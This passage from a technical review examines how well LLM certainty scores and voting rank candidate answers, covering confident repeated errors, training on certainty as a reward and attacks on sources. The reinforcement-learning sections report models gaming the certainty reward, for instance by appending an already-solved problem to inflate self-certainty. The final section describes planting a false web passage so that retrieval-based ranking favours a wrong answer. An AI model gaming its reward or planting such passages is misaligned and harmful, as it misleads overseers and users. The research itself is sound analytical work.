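Some evidence indicates that self-assessment can do better than these figures suggest. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared right and wrong attempts at questions with the same difficulty score. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models, and 0.78 on tasks where the model acts as an agent and may see direct signs of failure, such as an error message. But the right and wrong attempts didn't always come from the same question, so if the difficulty scores are rough,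 some of the 0.74 may reflect differences between questions.

### What this means for earlier results

Much of the evidence for certainty scores comes from pooling answers to different questions. This includes the AUROCs for semantic entropy and self-assessment, and Fu and colleagues' comparison of correct and incorrect solutions. Such results can't show how well a score ranks answers to the same question.

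Experiments that choose among sampled answers can test whether model certainty helps identify the correct answer to a question, but their gains are usually modest. Researchers who already have several graded answers per question can also test this by computing a within-question AUROC, without sampling more answers.

Wan and colleagues' original results are stronger than their pooled correlations would suggest. With five candidates, P-CRR cut GPT2-small's hallucinated replies on FaithDial from 8.8% to 2.4%. If every conversation had the same risk of hallucination and the scores followed bell curves of equal width, this reduction would require a within-question AUROC of about 0.75. If the risk varied between conversations, the required AUROC would probably be higher. A value of 0.75 is well above what Zhou and colleagues found for reasoning and similar to the probe's result on TriviaQA.

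Part of this may reflect a preference for FaithDial's style, which the classifier had also learned to favour. But the estimate still suggests that discrimination between answers to the same question depends on the task, and that results for maths or trivia may not apply to faithfulness to a supplied passage.

### When weak discrimination is enough

A weak score can still remove a useful share of errors if right answers are common. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability q, and a program samples two candidates and returns the one with the higher score. If A is the within-question AUROC, the chance of returning a right answer is

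q² + 2q(1 − q)A

The first term covers two right candidates, and the second covers one right and one wrong. Compared with a single answer, the chance of an error falls by a fraction q(2A − 1). With A = 0.65, roughly the value for Xi and colleagues' probe, the percentages are:

| Single answer correct | Higher-scoring of two correct | At least one correct | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 92.7 | 99 | 27% |
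| 50 | 57.5 | 75 | 15% |
| 10 | 12.7 | 19 | 3% |

Ranking adds as many percentage points of accuracy when the model is right 10% of the time as when it is right 90% of the time. However, it leaves almost all the errors at 10% accuracy and removes more than a quarter of them at 90%, so a second answer may be worth generating for a system that is already mostly right.

Sampling more candidates improves accuracy slowly. If the model is right half the time, A is 0.615 and the scores follow bell curves, the highest-scoring of ten answers is right about 65% of the time, although at least one of the ten is almost always right. Choosing the most common of the ten answers would often do better if the wrong answers differed from one another.

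Taubenfeld and colleagues' results support using weak scores in votes, but they come from models that often produced the right answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, Qwen3-14B was right only 6.6% of the time, and neither a vote nor the probe raised its accuracy above 8%.

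## When the model is certain and wrong

Ranking by certainty works only if at least one sampled answer is right and the score places it above the wrong ones. Both conditions can fail when a model gives the same wrong answer in most or all of its samples. The experiments on such errors measure whether answers are right, not whether they are faithful to a source text.

### Why more samples don't remove a shared error

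Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.4 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.6. A majority vote among five samples is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.32

The vote is therefore less accurate than a single sample, and it gets worse as the sample grows. These are the percentages for three such questions:

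| One sample right | Vote of 5 right | Vote of 25 right | At least one of 5 right | At least one of 25 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 68 | 85 | 99 | over 99.9 |
| 40 | 32 | 15 | 92 | over 99.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Extra samples make a vote more likely to pick the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is right. In the 40% case, the right answer is nearly always among the candidates, so a certainty score could still select it. In a weighted vote over many samples, each right candidate would need more than 1.5 times the weight of a wrong one, which is a large difference for scores that discriminate weakly between answers to the same question.

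Every selection rule fails when none of the sampled answers is right, and this is usually what happens when the model rarely produces the right answer. If a model gives the right answer 2% of the time, a set of five samples will lack it 90% of the time, and a set of 25 will lack it 60% of the time.

### Voting on hard science questions

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting lowers accuracy. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 64 times. A vote among the 64 answers was less accurate than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

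Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average because the losses are usually smaller than the gains. Voting can lower accuracy by at most 10 percentage points on a question the model gets right 10% of the time, but it can raise accuracy by up to 40 points on one the model gets right 60% of the time. Bahuguna's count gives a one-point loss the same weight as a 47-point loss, the largest for Qwen. It is also largely a measure of how often each model's most frequent answer was wrong (63% of the questions for Qwen and 69% for Llama). Voting is still the better choice for someone who cares only about average accuracy.

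The more serious problem is that agreement was a poor guide to when the vote was right:

| Share of samples giving the most frequent answer | Qwen, vote right | Llama, vote right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Even when at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the vote was right only about half the time. Llama's accuracy didn't rise with agreement, but its highest-agreement group had just 35 questions, and its single answers were barely better than guessing among four options.

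Bahuguna also drew new samples from Qwen to examine the probability of the answer letter. Even when a sampled answer disagreed with the majority, the model typically gave that answer's letter at least 780 million times the probability of the next option. The reasoning has evidently settled the answer by the time the model reaches the letter. Very large margins were somewhat more common among right answers when Bahuguna pooled all the questions, but not among answers to the same question. So the answer letter's probability, taken after a chain of reasoning, was almost useless for ranking. This part of the study covered only one model.

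### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case, where a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. For each question, they took a model's greedy answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if an NLI model classified all 16 answers as having the same meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

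Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors on SciQ, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. As models grow, a larger share of their errors is therefore the kind that sampling can't expose.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well several scores separate right answers from each kind of error. Averaging their results for four models on SciQ and TriviaQA gives these AUROCs:

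| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe of hidden states, trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy measures how much the samples differ in meaning, so it fails partly because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples did not differ. The other scores don't compare samples, so their drop is more informative. A model that repeats a wrong answer also tends to give it a high probability and to rate it as correct when asked.

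These AUROCs are calculated across different questions, so they measure how well a method detects errors, not how well it chooses among samples for the same question. Ranking the samples can't fix a self-consistent error, because all the samples have the same wrong meaning.

Some self-consistent errors would disappear with more samples or a higher temperature. If the right answer has a 5% probability at temperature 0.5, there is a 46% chance that none of 15 samples will contain it. But a larger sample would usually contain one or two right answers among many copies of the wrong one.

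### Two audits of agreement

Many systems treat agreement between samples as a sign that an answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this with 265,000 samples from three GPT-4.1 models. The samples came from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers per question. Ding then looked at the questions on which at least 80% of a participant's samples agreed. The percentages for GPQA Diamond were:

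| Model | All majority answers wrong | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority answers wrong at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48 | 59 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 42 | 59 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52 | 77 | 48 |

In two other comparisons, GPT-4.1 mini without step-by-step reasoning had error rates of 36% and 43% at this level of agreement. The full GPT-4.1 model's samples agreed most often, but its expected error rate when they did was 48%, only slightly below its overall rate of 52%. Agreement was most useful when the mini model reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, repeated samples mostly show how probable the answer letter is, and they have few independent steps at which to diverge.

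Chance does not explain most of these errors. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer with at least 80% agreement in every participant's samples, though that often meant only two or three participants. Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same in every order on only 56% of the questions, and the mini model's on only 35%. Both models also chose option D less often than they should have, whatever its content. A few questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer on file, so the true error rates may be somewhat lower.

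Newer models showed a similar pattern in a small check with ten samples for each of 48 questions. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 43% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

The picture changes on questions that models usually get right. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions on finance, most of them from professional exams. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering the options, with three variants of each kind. They then scored how consistent the original answer and the three new ones were, from 0 to 1. The results, for 23,170 such sets of answers, were:

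| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones, so inconsistency was a useful warning. But the models were so consistent overall that 60% of their errors were still in consistent answers. Zhang and colleagues report that 77.7% of these errors were identical in every variant. The true share may be higher, because about 96% of them had a perfect consistency score, which should mean identical answers.

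Answers with high agreement were wrong 48% of the time in one audit and about 6% of the time in the other. The two audits measured agreement differently, but most of the gap reflects how hard the questions were for the models. To know how often answers with 80% agreement are wrong, someone has to test them on similar questions with known answers.

Different models also share some of these errors, so using one model to check another will miss some of them. Zhang and colleagues found 3.5 times as many shared errors as expected if the two models failed independently, though hard questions alone would produce some excess. Tan and colleagues found less overlap. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

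### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model may repeat an error because it never learned the right answer. But *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can also be certain of a wrong answer to a question they have just answered correctly. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiments to more prompts and proposed a way to classify such errors.

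Both papers tested Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. To find out what a model knew, the researchers put three solved examples in the prompt and collected one greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5. They counted the model as knowing the answer if all six matched the listed one, and as not knowing it if none did. Fewer than 6% of the questions fell in between.

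They then asked the known questions again after a harmless introduction. One reads like a child asking for help with a school project. Another describes two students, Alice and Bob, preparing for a test that they only need to pass, and includes a few spelling mistakes. *HACK* added instructions to be truthful, several personas, and realistic requests that human raters judged to be neutral. The percentages of known questions that the three base models now got wrong were:

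| Introduction | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic request | 3.7–5.2 | 7.1–10.6 |
| Instruction to be truthful | 4.0–5.3 | 8.2–11.9 |
| Persona | 4.1–5.9 | 9.0–12.6 |
| Alice and Bob | 4.2–6.4 | 9.0–13.9 |

Telling the models to be truthful didn't prevent these errors. When one prompt's introduction asked for "fully correct and factual" information, Gemma changed its name for a solid with five flat faces from "pentahedron" to "pentagon". But the new prompts also contained one solved example instead of three, which may have caused some of the errors.

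To check that the models knew the answers, the researchers adjusted the models' hidden states in the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. This can bring out knowledge a model already has but can't add any. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. The two groups differ, but most errors in both remained.

### How many of these errors are certain

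Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most probable token, and semantic entropy. For each, they chose the threshold t that minimises

(wrong answers scoring above t) + (right answers scoring below t)

The threshold for counting an answer as certain was set using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Wrong answers are much rarer in practice, and keeping the natural ratio would have lowered the threshold, so even more errors would have counted as certain.

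In *HACK*, 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions were above the certainty threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. The share of all answers to known questions is smaller. On Natural Questions, Mistral erred on about 9% of the questions it knew and was certain in about 40% of those cases by first-token probability, so it was certain and wrong on 3 or 4 of every 100 questions it knew.

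"Certain" can also mean less than it suggests. Simhi and colleagues give these examples, all with the child's introduction:

| Model | Question, shortened | Earlier answer | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Measure of the number of species in an area | Biodiversity | Species richness | 0.31 |
| Mistral | Random genetic change in a small population | Genetic drift | Mutation | 0.49 |
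| Gemma-Instruct | Who played the mother in *Lost in Space*? | June Lockhart | Molly Parker | 0.89 |
| Llama-Instruct | Gas given off by concentrated hydrochloric acid | Hydrogen chloride | Hydrogen gas | 0.98 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban* | Scholastic | J.K. Rowling | 0.99 |

A probability of 0.31 indicates low certainty, although semantic entropy was 0 in that case. Not all of these answers are wrong, either. "Species richness" is the standard term for the number of species in an area, and Molly Parker played the mother in the 2018 remake of *Lost in Space*. A manual check of 40 errors in *HACK* found only one that exact matching had misjudged, but comparing an answer with the listed one won't reveal that a question has two right answers. The answers in the last two rows are clearly wrong, and the models gave them almost all of their probability.

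### Recurrence, instruction tuning and size

If certain errors were accidents, they should seldom recur when the prompt changes. The researchers measured recurrence with Jaccard similarity, the number of questions in both of two sets divided by the number in either. Comparing the child's introduction with Alice and Bob, and averaging over the six models and two question sets in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, the similarity by first-token probability was:

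| Errors compared | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 7% |
| Least certain errors | 18% |
| Certain errors | 28% |

High-certainty errors recurred far more often than randomly chosen ones. But so did the lowest-certainty errors, probably because a model's certainty about a given question tends to be similar under both prompts. Only about half of the increase in recurrence over random errors is specific to high certainty.

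Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made models more certain when they were wrong. With the child's introduction, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. A threshold that works for a base model may therefore let through many errors from its tuned version.

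When each model had its own threshold, the tuned versions were not consistently worse. In *HACK*, the share of Mistral's errors above the first-token threshold rose from 17.6% to 22.4% on TriviaQA after tuning but fell from 39.6% to 28.7% on Natural Questions. Greater size did not solve the problem either, as the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion version, and sometimes slightly more so.

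### What declining to answer misses

Simhi and colleagues next tested methods that abstain when certainty is too low. A substantial share of the errors got past all of them. The method that measured how many sampled answers differed did worst, while token probability and an entropy measure did somewhat better. A stricter threshold would have stopped more errors but also rejected more right answers.

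*HACK* scored each method by the share of high-certainty errors it stopped. Prompting the model to reflect on its answer stopped the fewest, followed by certainty scores. Probes of hidden states did better. The best was a probe trained on data in which 65% of the examples were high-certainty errors, but it led by only 1% to 5%, and most of these errors remained.

Certainty scores predictably do badly here, since the test consists of errors that had already passed a certainty threshold. But an ordinary probe did only slightly worse on these errors than on errors in general, so the hidden states must contain some information about truth that the certainty scores don't capture.

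### From thresholds to ranking

All of these tests compared the score of one greedy answer with a fixed threshold. None ranked several candidates, so they don't directly show that CRR fails. A wrong answer that passes a threshold could still score lower than a correct candidate.

Choosing by certainty often can't correct a confident error in a short factual answer. If the first token settles the answer and the wrong one has a probability of 0.8, all the other answers share the remaining 0.2, so ranking by token probability will return the wrong answer whenever it is among the candidates. Five samples will include a different answer at most 67% of the time, and at most 10% of the time if the wrong answer has a probability of 0.98.

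Ranking can also fail when the model's certainty is low. All the errors in these experiments came from greedy decoding, so the wrong answer's first token was the most probable one, even when its probability was only 0.3. A threshold would reject such an answer, but ranking by first-token probability would still select it. An agreement score might work better if the right answer's probability is spread over several wordings, and self-assessment might work better if the model rates the right answer above the wrong one when shown both.

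Simhi and colleagues sort errors into four cases, according to whether the model knows the answer and whether it is certain. In this table, the hydrochloric acid example is theirs, the drug example comes from Farquhar and colleagues' work on semantic entropy, and the other two are hypothetical:

| Knows the answer | Certain | Example | What ranking does | What a threshold does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
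| Yes | Yes | "Hydrogen gas" instead of hydrogen chloride, with probability 0.98 | Usually returns the error, because few or no candidates are right | Lets the error through |
| Yes | No | The target of sotorasib is KRAS G12C in some samples and G12D in others | Can return the right answer if the score favours it | Abstains, although the model knows the answer |
| No | Yes | Every sample repeats a myth that the model learned as fact | Returns the myth | Lets the myth through |
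| No | No | Five samples give five different opening years for a village library | Returns a guess, which is probably wrong | Abstains |

Ranking can mainly help when the model knows the answer but isn't certain, which was a small part of the problem in these experiments. With realistic prompts, Llama's errors on known questions made up only about 3% of each dataset. The model failed all six attempts on 31% of the questions in TriviaQA and 64% of those in Natural Questions. Ranking could also help with another 3% to 5% of questions, where the model gave a mixture of right and wrong answers.

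These figures probably understate what ranking could gain. A model that gives the right answer 20% of the time has about a one-in-four chance of missing it in all six attempts, and the researchers would then attribute the error to missing knowledge. Exact matching also rejects some right answers that are worded differently. Current models store far more facts than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so a smaller share of their errors should come from missing knowledge.

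A model can also pass the six-answer test on a fact it doesn't know securely. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered correctly in all 30 samples. Adding misleading context to the prompt cut its accuracy on them to 33.8%. Accuracy fell less on facts when the model also answered related questions correctly. In one test, it fell by 17.6% for the 35% of facts whose related questions the model answered best, and by 28.8% for the 35% whose related questions it answered worst. The four cases therefore separate knowing from not knowing too sharply.

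### Whether rephrasing the question helps

If a model knows an answer but errs under one prompt, sampling that prompt again will mostly repeat the error. Sampling from several phrasings of the question might avoid it. Suppose a model answers a set of questions correctly under 80% of phrasings and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Repeated sampling from one phrasing leaves accuracy at 80%. A majority vote over five phrasings would raise it to 94% if each phrasing fails independently.

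Errors that recur under every phrasing reduce this gain. If 10 questions in 100 fail under all phrasings and the rest fail under one phrasing in nine, a single phrasing is still right 80% of the time, but a vote over five reaches only 89%. Adding more phrasings cannot raise it above 90%.

The experiments with small models suggest that many errors don't recur. In *HACK*, errors under different kinds of introduction had a Jaccard similarity of 0.29 to 0.47. If the two sets are equally large, 45% to 64% of the errors under one introduction also occur under the other, so a vote could correct a good share of them. Errors the model makes with certainty recur more than an equal number of other errors, so rephrasing is likely to help least with these errors, even though they are the ones for which it would be most valuable.

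Stronger models leave less room for improvement. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, 60% of the errors were ones where the answer stayed consistent across the altered versions. Among the errors that were consistent under paraphrasing alone, 68.5% were identical in every version. Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question may help more than rewording it, at least for models as sensitive to position as those in Ding's audit.

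Rephrasing can also make a question slightly harder. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested eight models on 132 to 146 questions each. Seven were less accurate on paraphrases than on the original wording, by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points. GPT-4.1's accuracy, for example, fell from 94.4% to 90.5%. The more varied candidates that come from rephrasing would have to more than make up for that loss to be useful.

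Candidates from different prompts are also hard to rank, because token probabilities depend on the prompt. An introduction that invites short, direct answers may raise the scores of all its candidates, which would then win whether or not they were right. Scoring all the candidates under one common prompt makes them comparable, but if that prompt misleads the model, the wrong answer will score highest again. A vote with one candidate from each prompt avoids both problems and is the simpler method to test first on questions with known answers.

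## When training or hostile input raises the certainty score

A model's certainty score can become unreliable as a sign of correctness if the model is trained to raise that score, or if an attacker plants a false passage among its sources or tampers with the model itself.

### Turning ranked samples into training data

CRR has to generate several answers every time someone asks a question. A developer can instead rank samples in advance and train the model to prefer the better ones, so that a single answer is enough later. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, did this with Llama models of 7 billion parameters:

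1. The model writes ten short biographies of each person, or six answers to each medical question.
2. GPT-3.5 splits every response into claims and turns each claim into a question.
3. Llama-1 answers each of these questions 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest matching group, and the response's score is the average over its claims.
4. The program pairs up the responses to each prompt and marks the higher-scoring one as preferred.

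Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set gave up to 13,320. Training then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β [log π(w)/π₀(w) − log π(l)/π₀(l)])

Here w is the preferred response, l is the other one, π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The loss falls as w becomes more probable relative to l. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to the original.

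The score doesn't depend on whether the largest group of answers agrees with the claim. If a biography gives the wrong birth year but Llama-1 gives the right one all 20 times, the false claim gets a perfect score.

For comparison, Tian and colleagues also trained models on pairs ranked by how many claims Wikipedia supported. They measured factual accuracy by checking claims against Wikipedia. The percentages of wrong claims were:

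| Model and task | Before | Trained on certainty | Trained on Wikipedia checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 43.2 | 21.7 | 18.8 |
| Llama-1, medical | 37.0 | 35.8 | 29.3 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 29.9 | 15.4 | 10.5 |
| Llama-2, medical | 36.5 | 29.6 | 21.7 |
| Llama-2-Chat, biographies | 25.2 | 18.8 | 16.9 |
| Llama-2-Chat, medical | 36.4 | 35.5 | 31.8 |

The paper's headline figures are error reductions of 58% for biographies and 40% for medical answers, comparing the Wikipedia version of Llama-2 with Llama-2-Chat. Training on certainty gave reductions of 39% and 19% against the same baseline, but those models didn't start from Llama-2-Chat. Training Llama-2-Chat itself on certainty cut its error rate by 25% for biographies and only 2% for medical answers.

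The gains on biographies are still substantial, and the model can't have got them by exploiting the test, because the certainty scores didn't use Wikipedia. Some of the gains came from making fewer claims, as Llama-1's biographies went from 13.8 correct claims to 10.6 and from 12.2 wrong claims to 2.9.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a later version of this approach that also samples ten responses per prompt, but ranks them with an automatic fact-checker, VeriScore, instead of the model's certainty.

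### Certainty as a reward

Tian and colleagues scored their pairs once, before training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates new answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats hundreds of times, which gives the model many more chances to learn ways of raising the score without being right more often.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used self-certainty, the average distance of a model's token predictions from uniform, as the only reward. Their method, Intuitor, samples several responses to a problem and gives each one the advantage

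(its self-certainty − the group's mean) / the group's standard deviation

Three responses with scores of 15, 16 and 17 get advantages of −1.2, 0 and 1.2, whichever of them is right. Training therefore depends, as CRR does, on how well the score ranks responses to the same question. Zhou and colleagues found a within-question AUROC of 0.615 for self-certainty. At that level, the wrong response would get the higher reward in almost four of every ten pairs of a right and a wrong response.

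Intuitor still worked well in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. After training on 7,500 maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 67.3% to 79.2% on GSM8K and from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH-500. Training with the right answers raised accuracy to 82.6% and 63.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with the right answers to maths problems didn't help. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses low entropy as the reward and reports gains for Qwen, Mistral and Llama models.

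### Longer runs

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, tested models every 20 training steps. With self-certainty as the reward, the percentages of correct answers on MATH-500 were:

| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
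| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

Only the model specialised in maths kept improving. Rewarding low entropy at each token gave better results for some models. It raised Qwen3-4B from 59.1% to 79.8% by step 60, but Qwen2.5-3B's training collapsed before step 40.

The early gains may have had little to do with reasoning. At the start, 31 of Qwen2.5-3B's right answers were in the wrong format, so they didn't count. By step 20 there was only one. The total number of right answers in any format barely changed, from 291 to 289, and then fell to 261 by step 40. (The paper gives 235 for step 40, but its own breakdown adds up to 261.)

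Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to overconfidence. Words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe" became rarer as training went on, so the model had fewer points at which it might reconsider. In one response from late in training, Qwen3-1.7B set up a polynomial division correctly but added the x terms to get −5x instead of −13x, and gave the answer without checking it.

Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that Qwen2.5-3B kept its gains over two passes through the same maths problems, or about 117 steps. Both groups used the same batch size and the same penalty for moving away from the original model. They used different software, and perhaps different learning rates, but it isn't clear why their results differ so much.

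Studies of longer runs mostly support the less favourable result:

- In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), training on self-certainty collapsed after about 200 steps even with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The same model stayed stable when the reward was agreement with the majority answer.
- He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested five rewards based on certainty or agreement and tuned the settings for each. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. The most stable run they could design collapsed at about 1,000 steps.
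- Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor. Between steps 30 and 80, its average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while its accuracy on held-out maths problems fell from 73.4% to zero. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had improved in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, also fell to zero.

The amount of training data also affects stability. In experiments by He and colleagues with a majority-vote reward, training stayed stable for 600 steps with 128 problems or fewer, but not with 512 or more. They also trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answers were almost all wrong, and its scores on other maths competitions still improved. Learning those answers can't have helped the model, so the improvement probably came from something more general, such as better formatting.

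Lu and colleagues propose a stricter reward. It divides each response's tokens into ten overlapping bands, from most to least certain, and rewards a response only if it beats at least three quarters of the other responses in eight or more bands. With this reward, accuracy on the training problems fell from 75.2% midway through training to 71.1% at the end, compared with a fall from 68.6% to 24.6% for Intuitor. Accuracy under the stricter reward was still falling when training stopped. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers have not settled when training without right answers works.

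### How models raise each score

Training on these scores fails in ways that match their biases in ranking. In He and colleagues' experiments, rewarding an answer's total probability made responses too short, and rewarding mean log-probability or low entropy led to repetition. Self-certainty and majority voting stayed effective the longest. Zhao and colleagues found that an entropy reward made the small Qwen2.5-1.5B produce the same character whatever the prompt.

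Scoring the answers with a separate, unchanging copy of the model doesn't prevent training from inflating the certainty score. When Zhao and colleagues tried it, the model learned after about 100 steps to add an extra problem, already solved, to the end of its response. The easy text raised the average self-certainty, and accuracy collapsed. Updating the scorer along with the model prevented this in their run.

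Rewarding agreement leads to a different failure. According to *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained on majority votes can learn to put the same wrong answer in the final box every time, while its reasoning stays mostly intact. Its performance on programming and general knowledge then stays about the same. Rewarding self-certainty or low entropy concentrates probability on a few tokens, which also affects other tasks.

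Switching to another certainty score after training may not help, because training that raises one score tends to raise the others. Zhang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that rewarding self-certainty, mean log-probability or low entropy always reduces entropy, and entropy fell steadily in their experiments with all three. A study by He and colleagues found that majority-vote training also reduced entropy.

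None of this directly measures how well the scores rank candidates after training. Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty separated correct from incorrect MATH-500 responses better after training with Intuitor than with correct answers. But that comparison pools responses to different problems and comes from a run in which accuracy had not collapsed.

### Why ranking has less to choose from

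Training on agreement makes the most common answer more common. He and colleagues show that if training fully optimised the majority-vote reward at each round, the majority answer's probability p would become

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

where k is a constant above 1. Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by k. Suppose k = 2 and the model gives only two answers to a question. If the right answer starts at 60%, it is the majority answer and becomes more common. If it starts at 40%, the wrong answer does. The percentages are:

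| Rounds | Starts at 60%: one sample right | Starts at 60%: at least one of 5 right | Starts at 40%: one sample right | Starts at 40%: at least one of 5 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 99 | 40 | 92 |
| 1 | 75 | 99.9 | 25 | 76 |
| 2 | 86 | over 99.9 | 14 | 54 |
| 3 | 92 | over 99.9 | 8 | 33 |

On the first question, a single answer becomes nearly as good as the best of five, so ranking adds little. On the second, a perfect ranking could have found the right answer 92% of the time before training but only 33% afterwards. Each round of real training makes a smaller change in the same direction. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's top answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

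Experiments by He and colleagues show this effect on single problems. They trained a model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with mean log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's existing preference, right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) accordingly predicts that training on majority votes helps only while the vote is more accurate than a single answer.

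Ranking can't correct a wrong answer that all five candidates share, but a higher sampling temperature can restore some variety. If the answer is a single token, a temperature of 2 would raise the right answer in the last row from 8% to 22%, and 72% of sets of five would include it. In a long response, the same temperature would also cause more mistakes.

Training with right answers also makes samples more alike. Zhao and colleagues found that the variation in correctness among responses to the same problem fell to about the same level whether they trained with Intuitor or with right answers. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which training with right answers raised pass@1 but not pass@N. Ranking can gain at most the difference between pass@1 and pass@N, so it may help less with a model that has already had this training.

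### A false passage among the sources

An attacker can influence a model's certainty without access to the model. Many chatbots search for passages and add them to the prompt, so anyone who publishes a page that the search finds can change the prompt.

Suppose a user asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and the search returns a planted page that gives 1930 instead of 1932. These hypothetical probabilities show what might happen:

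| Year | Without the page | With the page |
|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1930 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Other years | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Without the page, ranking five candidates by token probability returns the correct answer, 1932, whenever at least one candidate has it, which is 97% of the time. With the page, ranking returns the wrong answer, 1930, more than 99.9% of the time, while a single unranked answer would be right 10% of the time.

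Agreement scores fail in the same way, because most of the candidates now answer 1930. Comparing each candidate with the planted page also favours 1930. Asking the model to assess its own answers may work no better if the page is still in the prompt. All these results would pass a test of faithfulness to that page, although the answer is false.

How much a real passage moves the probabilities depends on the model, the question and the other passages in the prompt. The effect can be large, as it was in Xu and colleagues' experiment with misleading context.

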